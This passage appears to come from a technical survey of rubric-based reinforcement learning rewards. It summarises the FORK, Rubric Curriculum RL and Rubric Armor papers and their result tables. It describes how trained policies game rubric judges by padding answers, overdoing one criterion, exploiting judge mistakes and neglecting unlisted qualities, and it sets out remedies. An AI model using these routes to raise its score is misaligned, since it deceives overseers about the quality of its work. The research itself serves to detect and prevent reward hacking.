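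*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance with the same base model and a different training judge. Training on the usual reward raised the share of presence criteria that medical answers met from 20.3% to 35.3%, but lowered the share of absence criteria they met from 40.4% to 37.2%.

The proposed remedy, FORK, combines coverage with precision, the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. To judge necessity, a judge matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that match it, so three sentences making the same point get a third each. The judge then sets a minimum credit for the response, and any sentence below it counts as unnecessary.

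With precision P and coverage C, the reward is

F = (1 + β²) · P · C / (β² · P + C).

This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 1, the formula gives the ordinary F1 score, and a larger β puts more weight on coverage. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, five of them necessary and correct, and covers 40% of the rubric. Its F1 score is 0.44. Adding ten more sentences, only one of them useful, might raise coverage to 50% but would lower precision from 50% to 30%. The usual reward would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, while F1 would fall to 0.38.

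The table shows results on medical prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The win rate is against the untrained model, judged without a rubric.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Usual rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Two added criteria, for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
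| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 |
| Overall preference over the untrained model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK with β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Adding criteria against padding and errors made almost no difference. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no criterion limits the penalty as well as the credit. Once an answer has lost the point for unnecessary content, more padding doesn't lower its score on that criterion and may satisfy another. FORK avoids this because every unnecessary sentence lowers precision a little further.

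Coverage was about 3 points lower with FORK than with the usual reward. At β = 1.25, coverage stayed at 35.8% and the share of absence criteria met rose to 42.9%. The win rates may favour FORK somewhat, because the judge was told to consider factual correctness, conciseness and relevance, which FORK rewards almost directly. Under different instructions, FORK at β = 1 won 84.8% of comparisons and the simpler preference reward won 80.8%, so FORK's main advantage over that reward is higher coverage.

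### Comparing answers and changing the criteria

A policy can also stop learning anything useful from a rubric because it already satisfies the judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories. With the standard reward, a judge read a fixed rubric and gave each story one score between 0 and 1. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model levelled off at about 55% to 65%. The stories repeated more word sequences, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

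This judge gave one score for the whole rubric, the approach that had worked as well as ProRubric in medicine. Giving a single score instead of summing separate criteria is therefore not enough when the rubric stays fixed and the score nears its ceiling.

Motwani and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. They had a frozen copy of the starting model compare each story with the others in its group, one criterion at a time, and used the share of comparisons won as the reward. They also began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, each earlier one counted for 12.5%.

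Pairwise comparison bounds the reward without letting it saturate. If all eight stories in a group have a clear plot, a yes-or-no criterion gives them equal credit, while pairwise comparison can still give the clearest story a score of 1 and the least clear a 0. The policy therefore still has an incentive to improve, but also to overdo whatever the criterion measures. When the researchers trained on a single criterion for 200 steps, scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. They used this result to choose the interval between new criteria.

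The full method won 73.9% of comparisons against the untrained model on a fiction benchmark, while the standard rubric reward won 57.5%. Pairwise rewards without the curriculum reached 69.6%, and the curriculum without pairwise rewards reached 55.7%. The curriculum mattered more in medicine, where HealthBench scores improved by 8.3% with the standard reward, 13.4% with the curriculum alone and 14.6% with both. Medical criteria are often easier to check, so comparing answers may add less there.

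Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a model's evaluation, but the annotators did not compare the method with the standard rubric reward. Motwani and colleagues also tested random dropout with the standard reward. Dropout raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7% on the fiction benchmark but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another writing benchmark, so its benefits may not extend to every task.

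### What the list leaves out

None of these methods can credit or penalise anything the reward doesn't check. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks.

Their method looks for such gaps before training. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the flaw is serious. A third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work. This repeats for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics chose the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained on the revised rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons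 with policies trained on rubrics written in other ways.

This search covers only flaws that the attacking model generates, and it looks for bad answers with full marks. A policy can exploit a bad answer without full marks if it scores higher than a good one, as in the fever example, where the long answer scores 0.67. A yes-or-no criterion reliably prevents only repeated reward for meeting that same criterion. The policy can still raise its score by padding an answer to meet other criteria, exploiting the judge's mistakes or neglecting qualities missing from the list.
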